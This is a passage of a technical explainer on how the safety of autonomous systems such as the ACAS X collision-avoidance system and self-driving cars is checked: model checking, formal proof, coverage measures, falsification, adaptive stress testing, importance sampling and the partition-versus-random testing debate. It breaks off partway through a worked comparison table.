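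**Model checking** explores every state of a finite model to establish whether a stated property holds. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied a probabilistic form of it to their reconstruction of an earlier version of ACAS X. In their model, the intruder's vertical speed changes randomly every second, and a pilot who has not yet obeyed an ordinary climb or descend instruction has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to do so. For every starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft cross, they calculated the probability that the two would pass within 100 ft of each other vertically.

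From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was about 7 in 10,000. When the pilot always reacted at once, it fell to 2.3 in 100 million, so slow or absent reactions caused most of the near collisions. With such a prompt pilot, a tester running random simulations from the worst state would need about 43 million encounters on average to see one near collision. The model checker could calculate the probability directly and produce an example of a near collision, in which the intruder climbed and then reversed at exactly the wrong moment.

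The analysis also found that the system gave no instruction when two aircraft were flying level, less than 100 ft apart in height and less than about 12 seconds from crossing, even though a near collision was likely. The chance of reaching this situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state. Another search found cases in which the system raised an alert, cancelled it and then raised it again.

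These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions about how pilots and intruders behave, and the model closely follows the one that ACAS X's designers used to compute the table. If real pilots behave differently, the table and the check may share the same error. The calculations also used a grid of speeds and heights. A finer grid gave lower collision probabilities, which suggests that the coarse grid overestimates the risk, though von Essen and Giannakopoulou note that this result does not guarantee that it does.

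**Formal proof.** Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, started from the geometry of flight instead. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other, and worked out where each instruction would prevent one. For an instruction to climb, an intruder at horizontal distance *r* and relative height *h* is in the safe region if, at every future time *t*,

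$$|r-r_v t|>500 \quad\text{or}\quad h-h_n(t)<-100.$$

Here *r_v* is the closing speed, and *h_n(t)* is the height that the pilot's aircraft will have gained relative to the intruder if the pilot climbs as gently as the instruction allows. At every time *t*, the condition requires the two aircraft to be far enough apart horizontally unless the intruder is at least 100 ft below. Climbing harder only increases the separation.

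Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to prove that no near collision can occur if the encounter starts in a safe region and every later instruction satisfies the corresponding condition. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, but it reduced checking the infinitely many paths the aircraft might follow to one calculation per table entry. A 480-core cluster then checked the table under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration in about eight days.

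### What the counterexamples mean

The 2015 check assumed a three-second delay before the pilot reacts and found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the table. A counterexample is a state in which the table's instruction fails the safety condition but another available instruction would satisfy it. The researchers did not prove all of the other 97.7% safe, because it includes states in which no instruction could satisfy the condition.

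The 2016 paper by Jeannin and colleagues gives a counterexample in which following ACAS X's advice makes an encounter more dangerous. Two aircraft approach head-on from 4,000 ft apart, closing at 200 ft per second, so they pass after 20 seconds. The intruder starts 600 ft higher and descends at 25 ft per second, while the other aircraft climbs at 33 ft per second. If both continue, the climbing aircraft will pass 560 ft above the intruder. But ACAS X issues an instruction not to climb. If the pilot levels off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft gains only about 68 ft more while the intruder descends 500 ft, and they pass about 30 ft apart.

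The ACAS X team had found this flaw independently through simulation and was already correcting it. The exhaustive check also mapped all the other entries with similar problems, and the researchers turned many of these into simulated stress tests. In many of those tests, the full system avoided the near collision by correcting its first instruction a few seconds later. The original safety condition did not account for such corrections, because it required each instruction to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever.

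Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition that allows for a later correction. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining cases are more worrying. In one, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min with an intruder 300 ft above it descending at 3,000 ft/min. The table's instruction is to keep descending. Even the strongest later instruction, to descend at 2,500 ft/min, cannot get the aircraft out of the way, although an immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

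None of these counts is a failure probability. The designers placed more table entries at close distances, and some entries describe encounters that hardly ever happen. The safety conditions are also cautious, so an instruction can fail them without causing a near collision. The percentage also depends on which states the researchers count. In the 2016 check without later corrections, they examined only the roughly 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not yet told the pilot to act, and the roughly 15 billion counterexamples made up nearly 8% of those.

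The guarantee for the remaining entries requires perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who obeys within the assumed delay. It covers only the score table, not the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for coordination with other aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the restriction on the intruder by proving safe regions for one that manoeuvres, even in ways that interfere with the avoidance.

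The check also covered only the table entries, although an aircraft in flight is nearly always between them. If the same instruction is best at all the surrounding entries, testers need to check only those entries, but if the best instruction differs among them, interpolation can select one that is best at none of them. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their work a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

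### From a table to neural networks

A version for drones, ACAS Xu, replaces the table with 45 neural networks. Each takes five inputs, such as distance and speed, and scores five possible instructions. Programs can prove statements about networks this small, but usually only for limited regions of the input space or particular properties. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions. The proofs ruled out every wrong instruction in 125 of them and only particular wrong instructions in the other 52.

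*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) examines the property that a network should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower. All 45 networks should have this property, but 34 violated it at least once. For one of them, the method proved that violations made up at least 2.35% of the inputs to which the property applied. This lower bound is more informative than a single counterexample, but it weights all inputs equally, however often they occur in flight.

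A property of this kind also concerns one decision at a time, whereas a near collision can result from several decisions together. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists this cumulative effect among the main difficulties, along with the size of the state space and the opacity of the networks.

### Complete test suites for simpler software

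Some software can be tested completely even when its inputs are continuous. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous freight train. The train's controller receives its position and speed, a warning of any obstacle, and permission to travel up to a certain point. It then commands the engine to accelerate, coast or brake. Position can take infinitely many values, but the controller only compares it with a few thresholds.

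Inputs that give the same results in all these comparisons form a class, and this controller has 28 classes. One class contains every case in which the power is on, the track is clear, the destination is far away, the position estimate is reliable and the train is speeding. The controller should brake in all these cases, so one test value can represent them. The controller has six internal states. A standard method generates about 600 tests of at most four steps each, which together reach every state, apply every class of input there and check the result.

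Such a test suite is complete if every correct program passes it and every faulty program fails at least one test. This guarantee holds only if testers know the maximum number of states in the program and the program uses the same conditions for its decisions as the model. Suppose the speed limit is 22 m/s but a programmer has typed 25. A test at 30 m/s would pass, although the train would not brake at 23 m/s. A hidden seventh state could cause a fault that appears only after a longer sequence of inputs. Testers can rule out both problems by analysing the source code. Without the code, they have to allow for extra states, and the test suite grows exponentially with the number they allow for.

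Eder and colleagues limit the method to individual software modules and exclude neural networks. The tests also do not form realistic journeys, because the train's reported position may jump from near the destination to far away. Eder and colleagues therefore propose adding realistic journeys, mostly in simulation and some on a real train. The journeys on the real train should trigger every normal change of state in the module's model at least once. This gives testers a definite list of state changes to repeat on the real train, which few coverage measures for driving provide.

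### Grids and situation coverage in driving

A car that steers using a camera and a neural network has no finite decision table or short list of thresholds to test. Testers can lay a grid over its parameters, but success at two neighbouring points doesn't prove success between them unless testers know how quickly the outcome can change. For example, if they could prove that changing the initial gap in a cut-in by 1 m changes the closest distance by at most 1 m, then a run with a 20 m gap and a closest distance of 3 m would rule out collisions for all gaps between 17 m and 23 m. Testers rarely have such a limit for learned systems, because a trivial change to an image can alter the output. A finer grid helps, but halving the spacing in ten dimensions multiplies the number of tests by about a thousand.

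Because most combinations will go untested, situation coverage aims to spread the tests evenly. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a system called SitCov on this idea and tried it in the driving simulator CARLA. In the tests, a car that relied on a single camera met another vehicle at a T-junction. They defined 12 combinations of routes for the two vehicles and eight environmental conditions, such as fog, rain and road friction, each divided into six bins. SitCov tracked which bins it had used and favoured the least used.

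To compare SitCov with random selection, Tahir and Alexander deliberately put three faults into the car's software, one at a time. They ran 100 tests per method for each version of the software and subtracted the 30 crashes that each method had produced without an added fault:

| Added fault | Extra crashes with SitCov | Extra crashes with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Car ignores detections below 95% confidence | 28 | 39 |
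| Car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 21 | 24 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles that are extremely close | 7 | 10 |

Tahir and Alexander conclude that the two methods reveal faults about equally well. Random selection did slightly better each time, but with 100 runs per method, even the largest difference could easily be due to chance.

Coverage did give a more even picture of where the car failed. Random selection tried some junction situations so rarely that their failure rates were erratic, and a few reached 100%. SitCov tried each of the 12 situations about eight times. In its runs, crashes became more common as water on the road increased and added noise to the camera images, but not as friction fell. Developers could use these results to decide what to repair. But eight runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If four of them end in a crash, the 95%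 confidence interval for the true rate is 16% to 84%.

In the same experiment, even evenly spread runs may cover little of the space. Twelve junction situations and eight conditions with six bins each make 20,155,392 combinations, and 100 runs can cover at most 0.0005% of them. If testers count each dimension separately, however, 12 well-chosen runs could achieve 100% coverage by including every junction situation and every bin at least once.

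Neuron coverage is weak for a similar reason. A test set can activate every unit but miss most combinations of active units, and those combinations determine the output. NIST considers it far from clear that neuron coverage is significantly related to safety.

### What "100% covered" can hide

Wide bands raise a coverage figure but can hide failures. Suppose testers split gaps of 5 m to 40 m into five equal bands, so that the first runs from 5 m to 12 m. The car from the earlier example, which fails whenever it has less than 9 m of room, would pass a test at 11 m, and the whole band would count as covered.

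Dimensions that testers leave out are harder to notice, because coverage is measured only over the dimensions they include. Suppose they run all 9,765,625 combinations of ten parameters with five values each, so that both full and pairwise coverage are 100%. They then realise that the height of the sun matters too. If they divide it into five values and have tested only one, their coverage of the full space drops to 20%. Pairwise coverage drops only to 85%, because most pairs don't involve the sun.

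Even the exhaustive check of ACAS X, which covered every relevant table entry, did not cover turning intruders or errors in the measured position, because the table has no dimensions for them. SitCov's junction had no pedestrians, so no number of runs would have shown how the car behaves around them. Field testing can reveal a missing dimension when something happens that the simulation's parameters cannot describe.

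### Is there a theory of coverage for automated vehicles?

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking, thinks no adequate theory exists yet. In an October 2026 interview for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), he said that robotaxi companies have no scientific method for proving their cars safe. He argued that claims of 10 billion or more simulated miles without an accident mean nothing unless companies relate those miles to real ones and state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration of the tests.

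His deeper objection is that testing requires a theory of coverage, a way of proving that the tests include every possible dangerous situation. He thinks conventional software has a mature theory of coverage but automated vehicles do not. He estimates that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres, which engineers can verify individually, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. If any manoeuvre can follow any other, 15 manoeuvres make 225 sequences of two and 759,375 sequences of five, even before engineers vary the traffic or weather.

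Sifakis has a stake in the matter because he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre at CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis, since June 2026. The company is applying his recommended piecemeal approach to passenger pick-up and drop-off, using both simulation and real cars.

He is right to criticize simulated mileage, because a billion easy miles may contain no hard cases. But Waymo's crash record, which samples real operation, supports a claim about injuries on the roads where its cars drive without any list of dangerous situations. He therefore goes too far in saying that there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe without a coverage criterion. He also overstates the assurance that testing gives for conventional software. The guarantee for the train controller applies only to a module whose states and decision conditions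 testers know, and NIST considers one common measure, the share of program statements that tests execute, a poor guide to correctness.

*Measuring Combinatorial Coverage of System State-space for IV&V* (Kuhn and Kacker, 2012) accepts that testers generally cannot cover a full state space to any significant level, and proposes measuring coverage of combinations of a few factors instead. A NIST report suggests applying such measures to existing tests and then adding tests for the combinations they miss, since large test suites often cover many combinations by accident. It also says the coverage figure can help testers understand how much risk remains, but this is true only in a limited sense because the figure doesn't account for how often each untested combination occurs. NIST (2021) is more cautious about a newer set of coverage measures, which it presents as research tools whose value later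 work must establish.

The list of missing combinations is often more useful than the coverage percentage. If testers find that no run has combined heavy rain with a left turn across traffic, they can simulate that case next, or the manufacturer can exclude it from the ODD until they have simulated it.

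## How does simulation find rare failures and estimate their probability?

Testers who use coverage measures spread tests over the state space without regard to where the system is likely to fail. They can also steer the simulation towards failures by using the result of each run to choose the next. Sometimes they want an example of a failure for developers to study and repair. At other times they want the failure probability *θ*, to decide whether the system is safe enough to release. People often confuse these tasks, but neither a deliberate search for failures nor a grid of tests can show how often failures happen in real use.

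In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) add a third task, finding the most likely failure. The survey covers black-box methods, in which testers feed the system inputs and observe what it does without analysing its code. These methods therefore also work on neural networks too large for formal proofs.

### Searching for a failure

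Falsification is the search for any run in which the system breaks a stated requirement. It starts with a requirement precise enough for a computer to check, which engineers usually write in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, they would write a ban on near collisions, with the limits used earlier for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, as

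$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h<500\ \wedge\ d_v<100)$$

Here □ means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and *d_h* and *d_v* are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet.

Testers then need to score how close each run came to breaking the requirement, because nearly all runs pass and a plain "pass" doesn't show where to search next. For a cut-in, the score can be the smallest gap during the run. The car from the earlier example, which needs 9 m of room, scores 11 m if the other car cuts in 20 m ahead and 3 m if it cuts in 12 m ahead. For the aircraft, either kind of separation is enough, so the score at each moment is the larger of *d_h* − 500 and *d_v* − 100. The run's score, which engineers call its robustness, is the lowest of these values. A negative score means the aircraft came too close.

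Finally, an optimiser changes the inputs to lower the score. If it could adjust only the gap, it would try smaller gaps and soon find the collisions below 9 m. Real searches adjust many inputs at every time step, such as the wind, the sensor noise and the acceleration of each surrounding car. Some optimisers treat a whole run as a list of numbers. Others build the run piece by piece and extend the most dangerous partial runs, or use reinforcement learning to train a program that controls the traffic. Corso and colleagues describe a method that starts from a failure and works backwards in time. It needs more computation than the usual forward search but was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system.

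A poorly designed robustness score can mislead the search. For example, horizontal distances between aircraft are much larger than vertical ones and can dominate the score. Testers can correct this by rescaling the variables, but only if they know the range of each one. Falsification also tends to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). If a search finds nothing, the system may be safe or the optimiser may have got stuck.

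The crashes that simulation finds may be unrealistic. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared two earlier crash generators with real crashes. In the generated crashes, the other cars mostly kept accelerating towards the tested car until impact, whereas real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches. Their generator, CrashSim, finds a similar case in a small library of reconstructed crashes and uses that crash's timing and movements to guide the simulated traffic. Its crashes were closer to real ones in braking, reaction times and the mix of crash types. They used it to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. The realistic mix shows what share of crashes belongs to each type, so it does not give the probability of a crash.

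In most simulations, the other road users follow a script or simple rules. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an automated car avoids a scripted one, but two automated cars with the same starting points and destinations collide because each reacts to the other. The paper's search method, EVITA, puts several automated cars into each scenario. It favours scenarios in which the cars change their plans often and in varied ways, while keeping the number of cars small. In the paper's experiments, EVITA triggered a wider variety of interactions than an earlier tool for testing several automated cars together.

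### Searching for the most likely failure

A search without limits can almost always produce a crash. An oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, for instance, and no driver could avoid it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely path to a failure. They give a reinforcement-learning program control over everything random in the simulation, and reward it as follows:

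$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

*R_E* is a fixed reward for reaching a failure, and *d* is the distance by which the run missed one. The last line uses the probability *p(x | s)* of the random event *x*, such as a gust of wind, in the current state *s*. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if *R_E* is large enough, the program learns first to reach a failure and then to make the path to it as likely as possible.

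Suppose a car crashes if the driver ahead makes an emergency stop for no reason, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It also crashes if three mildly unusual events happen in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three events together are ten times as likely as the emergency stop. Their log probabilities add up to −6.9, compared with −9.2 for the stop, so the program ranks them higher. Developers would probably also learn more from the three events.

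Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X. They had only a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. Another version of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for likely encounters in which the new one fails and the old one does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, and it would also suit a fleet whose software changes often. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to cars, where deep reinforcement learning discovered likelier failures than the original tree search, and did so more efficiently.

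Knowing the probability of the most likely failure is not enough to determine *θ*, the total probability of failure. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand other failures are each half as likely, *θ* is about 500 in a million.

### Why plain random simulation is slow

Testers who draw *n* scenarios at random from the operational profile should expect *nθ* failures. As with the count of road deaths, the random error is about the square root of that number. The relative error *ε* is therefore about 1/√(*nθ*), which gives

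$$n \approx \frac{1}{\theta\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses this relation to explain why plain sampling is impractical. To estimate a probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that value, testers need 100 million runs, which will contain about 100 failures. At a minute and a half per run, that would take one computer 285 years. The actual error would still exceed 10% about one time in three, and keeping it within 10% with 95% confidence would take 384 million runs.

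### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real use, then correcting for the exaggeration. Testers replace the operational profile *p(x)* with a sampling distribution *q(x)* and calculate

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

As before, *I* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p/q* is the weight of each run. If a scenario is 500 times as common in the simulation as in real use, a failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

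In the earlier example, the car failed in cut-ins that left it less than 9 m of room, which made up 2 in every 10,000 scenarios in one city. Suppose the testers don't know this limit but suspect that gaps below 12 m are dangerous, and that such close cut-ins make up 1 in every 1,000 scenarios. They set the simulator to draw close cut-ins half of the time, so each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 are close cut-ins, and about 100 of these end in failure. The estimate is

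$$\hat\theta=\frac{100\times 0.002}{1{,}000}=0.0002,$$

which is correct, with a standard error of about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need roughly 550,000 runs for the same precision. Without the weights, the testers would report a failure rate of 10%.

A perfect sampling distribution would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability *θ*, and a single run would give the exact answer. But testers would need to know *θ* already to construct this distribution, so they approximate it. In the cross-entropy method, they run a batch of scenarios, take the most dangerous few per cent, shift the sampling distribution towards them and repeat. A method that estimates *θ* this way also finds failures and can rank them by likelihood. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023)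 concludes that testers can accomplish all three tasks by concentrating on estimation.

Multilevel splitting, a related technique, approaches a rare failure in stages. Testers might run 1,000 random scenarios, keep the 100 with the worst scores, and refill the set with randomly altered copies that still follow the operational profile. If it takes six rounds to reach a collision, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The technique needs far fewer than 100 million runs, but it can miss a failure in an early round if the scenarios around it look safe.

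### Large-scale use in driving

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a complete driving system in a realistic simulator. They simulated a 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in California with six vehicles, five of them controlled by neural networks that imitated recorded human drivers. The cross-entropy method varied the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of the networks. It shifted the sampling towards cases in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster. Dangerous events, which they defined by a very short time to collision, became 2 to 20 times as frequent as in plain sampling.

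The gain over a whole project may be smaller, because learning the sampling distribution also takes simulation runs. In the experiment that O'Kelly and colleagues used to tune the method, they learned the distribution over 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, then used another 100,000 runs to produce the estimate. The first 500,000 runs are worthwhile only if testers need high precision or can reuse what they have learned.

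One obstacle to larger gains is the number of random choices in a drive. If a sampler changes hundreds of decisions by other drivers, the run's weight is a product of hundreds of ratios, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by adjusting fewer than 2% of the nearby cars' manoeuvres. In their simulated motorway traffic, cars normally behave as Michigan drivers did in recorded data, but when one of them could endanger the tested car, the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre by that car more likely.

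Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide how likely the dangerous manoeuvre should be. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because crashes were too rare to learn from. They therefore removed every moment without danger, more than 99% of the training data, and joined the rest together. They also tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic.

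The following table gives the number of tests needed for an estimate accurate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Experiment | Plain sampling | Accelerated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, motorway, first driving model | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, motorway, second driving model | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
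| 2023, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| 2023, real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These speed-ups are large, but the exact figures are uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the 2021 tests of the second model ten times at each of three settings, the average number of tests ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, well below the 23,200 in the table. The two track results also have not been checked directly, because nobody can run 25 million tests with a real car.

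For the 400 m motorway test, Feng and colleagues compared the accelerated results with 234 million plain simulations. The weighted crash rates agreed with the plain ones for each type of crash, within the precision of the test. The accelerated traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes, but the speed-up was only 2,100 times because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

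### When the sampler misses a failure

Importance sampling usually underestimates the probability of failure when its sampling distribution gives too little weight to some of the failures, and the estimate's apparent uncertainty can still be small.

Suppose the car in the worked example also fails when a vehicle has stopped just beyond a bend, which happens in 3 of every 10,000 scenarios. The true failure probability is then 0.0005. The testers didn't think of this case, so it can occur only among the 500 or so runs that aren't close cut-ins. There is an 86% chance that none of those runs includes it, in which case the testers report 0.0002 with a standard error of 0.00002, about 15 standard errors below the true value. If a stopped vehicle does turn up once, that failure has a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to 0.0022, more than four times too high. The estimates are correct on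 average over many repetitions, but testers normally run the experiment only once.

The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if *q(x)* is above zero for every scenario that can occur in real use and end in failure. If the sampler can never draw a scenario with a stopped vehicle, for example, the estimate is wrong on average, and more runs won't correct it.

Published experiments show signs of this error. O'Kelly and colleagues compared their importance-sampling estimates with results from 1.3 million plain runs at four danger thresholds, and the importance-sampling estimates were lower at three of them. At one threshold, plain sampling gave 133 dangerous events per 100,000 runs, with a standard error of 3, while importance sampling gave 108, with a standard error of 10. For a second driving system, which was camera-based, the importance-sampling estimates were lower at all four thresholds.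 Chance could explain part of this pattern because the four thresholds share the same runs, but we would also expect it from a sampler that visits some dangerous situations too rarely.

The error was clearer in a variant of the 2023 method, in which the network learned only from traffic it generated itself. The finished sampler underestimated the true crash rate, even though a rising crash rate during training had suggested progress. Feng and colleagues traced the problem to the training method and fixed it by collecting training data with a separate, unchanging sampler.

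Testers have several ways to check for missed failures:

- They can compare the result with plain simulation on an easier problem, such as a weaker driving system or a looser definition of danger, where failures are common enough to count.
- They can average the weights of all runs, including those without a failure. The result should be close to 1, and a much lower figure suggests that the sampler has neglected part of the operational profile. But this check can't detect a small gap. In the example with the stopped vehicle, the average would be about 1 even when the sampler missed it.
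- They can run separate falsification searches from different starting points, then calculate how often the sampler would have drawn each failure they find.
- They can mix in natural behaviour. In the 2021 method, the potentially dangerous car still follows the recorded distribution with probability *ε*, which limits the weight of each adjusted manoeuvre to 1/*ε*. Feng and colleagues recommend a value of 0.5, which still left plain sampling hundreds of times slower.

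Plain runs are the most reliable check for missed failures, but they are also the slowest. By the zero-failure bound, if 3/*p* plain runs produce no unexpected failure, testers can be 95% confident that the missed failures have a total probability below *p*. In the stopped-vehicle example, 10,000 plain runs would probably have revealed the problem, but for failures with a probability of one in a million, testers would need 3 million. Importance sampling can therefore give a precise estimate from few runs, but those runs alone can't show that no failures were missed.

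DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a workflow in which testers find the region where failures are likely, focus their tests on it and then certify the failure probability statistically. Anyone relying on such a certificate should ask how thoroughly the testers looked for failures outside that region.

### What the probability depends on

Every estimate of this kind applies to a particular simulator and an assumed operational profile. For the second city in the earlier example, where close cut-ins were a tenth as common, the testers could reuse their 1,000 runs and divide the weights of the close cut-ins by ten. They would still need to know how often cut-ins happen there.

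Knowledge of natural frequencies is scarcest for the events that matter most. If the recorded traffic contains only four cut-ins as close as the ones that cause crashes, their natural frequency is uncertain by about 50%. That error carries over into every weight, and running more simulations doesn't reduce it. A standard error calculated from the simulated runs doesn't include it.

The data also limit which conditions an estimate covers. The 2021 study used only motorway driving on dry roads in daylight. The 2023 study varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left out weather. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their probability is only meaningful if testers can estimate how other drivers behave. They argue that the search is still useful for finding dangerous scenarios when the traffic model is inaccurate. Developers can judge whether such a scenario is plausible, but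 an error in the traffic model affects the estimated probability without being noticed. Finding dangerous scenarios and estimating their probability also both depend on whether the real car would fail where the simulated one does.

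## When do chosen scenarios reduce risk more than sampled operation?

Developers repair most of the failures that testing reveals, so they also need to know which way of picking tests leaves the system safest after the repairs. They can choose scenarios that look dangerous or fill gaps in coverage, or they can sample scenarios from operation. Software engineers debated this choice long before car developers faced it.

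### The dispute in software testing

Partition testing divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries at least one input from each. It works perfectly if the program treats all the inputs in a class alike, as in the train controller described earlier. Random testing ignores the classes and draws inputs from a probability distribution, ideally the operational profile.

Duran and Ntafos found in 1984 that partition testing was only slightly better than random testing. In one of their simulations, 32 random tests were as likely to find a failure as 25 partitioned ones. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the number of classes, the tests per class and the failure rates. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing in this model, and making the classes more uniform hardly changed the relative effectiveness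 of the two methods.

Partition testing was clearly better than random testing only when failures were concentrated in classes that random inputs seldom reached. In one experiment, Hamlet and Taylor used 24 such hidden classes. If each had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, partition testing won clearly, but at 0.1% random testing was significantly better. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by testing more heavily where failures are likely. Testers should therefore define classes around where they suspect failures, for example by giving extra tests to code that changed late in the project or that the least experienced programmer wrote.

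Hamlet and Taylor were more critical of partition testing as evidence of reliability. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs, testers need about 4.6 million sampled runs without a failure. One successful test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs, however cleverly the testers chose the classes. But Hamlet and Taylor thought partition testing was the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they first appear in use.

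### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Comparing methods by their chance of finding a failure treats all failures as equally important, but some faults cause failures far more often than others. Edward Adams of IBM studied faults in nine large IBM systems over many years of use and estimated how often each would cause a failure. According to *Software Metrics Programs* (1999), about 34% of the known faults in each system would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation, and less than 2% would cause one at least every five years.

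Sources differ on the first figure, the share of faults that were 5,000-year faults. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) also gives one third, citing Adams's 1984 paper. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) puts it at more than 60%, as do Zhao and colleagues, who cite an IBM report from 1980. It is therefore doubtful that most of the faults were 5,000-year faults, but the argument depends only on a few faults causing most failures. The evidence for that is old and narrow. In *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), Jones calls Adams's data set tiny, though it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software.

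A fault that causes a failure once every five years on average causes as many failures as a thousand faults that each cause one every 5,000 years. Littlewood uses this to explain how software with thousands of faults can still be reliable. Zhao and colleagues apply it to automated driving and warn that if chosen scenarios reveal only 5,000-year faults, repairing them may improve safety less than repairing fewer five-year faults found by sampling.

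Rare faults matter more in a car than in an office computer. A robotaxi driving day and night at 25 mph would cover about 1.1 billion miles in 5,000 years. If a fault that appeared on average once in that time killed someone each time, a dozen such faults would match the 2013 US rate of traffic deaths per mile.

### Expected risk after testing and repair

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared the methods by how often the program fails after testers have fixed the faults they found. They measured a fault's importance only by its frequency, but noted that testers could apply the model separately to failures of each severity. Zhao and colleagues applied the simplest version of the model to automated vehicles, treating logical scenarios as the classes and ordinary driving as a series of random tests.

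Suppose that all of a car's failures come from one failure region, a set of scenarios that a single repair would fix. A scenario drawn from real operation falls in this region with probability *q*, so the failure probability *θ* is *q* before testing. Testers then sample *t* scenarios independently. The chance that all of them miss the region is (1 − *q*)*ᵗ*. In that case *θ* stays at *q*, and otherwise the repair reduces it to zero. The expected value is

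$$E[\theta_{\text{sampled}}]=0\cdot\left[1-(1-q)^t\right]+q(1-q)^t=q(1-q)^t.$$

For chosen scenarios, testers divide the ODD into *n* classes and run *t/n* tests in each. Suppose the failure region lies entirely within one class, which makes up a share *P* of real operation. If tests within that class hit the region as often as real operation there would, each has a chance *q/P* of finding it. Tests in the other classes cannot find it, so

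$$E[\theta_{\text{chosen}}]=q\left(1-\frac{q}{P}\right)^{t/n}.$$

The next table works this out for a failure probability of 0.0001, 10,000 tests and 50 classes.

| | Faulty class makes up 0.1% of operation | Faulty class makes up 50% of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a test in the class finds the fault | 10% | 0.02% |
| Tests in the class, sampled operation | About 10 | About 5,000 |
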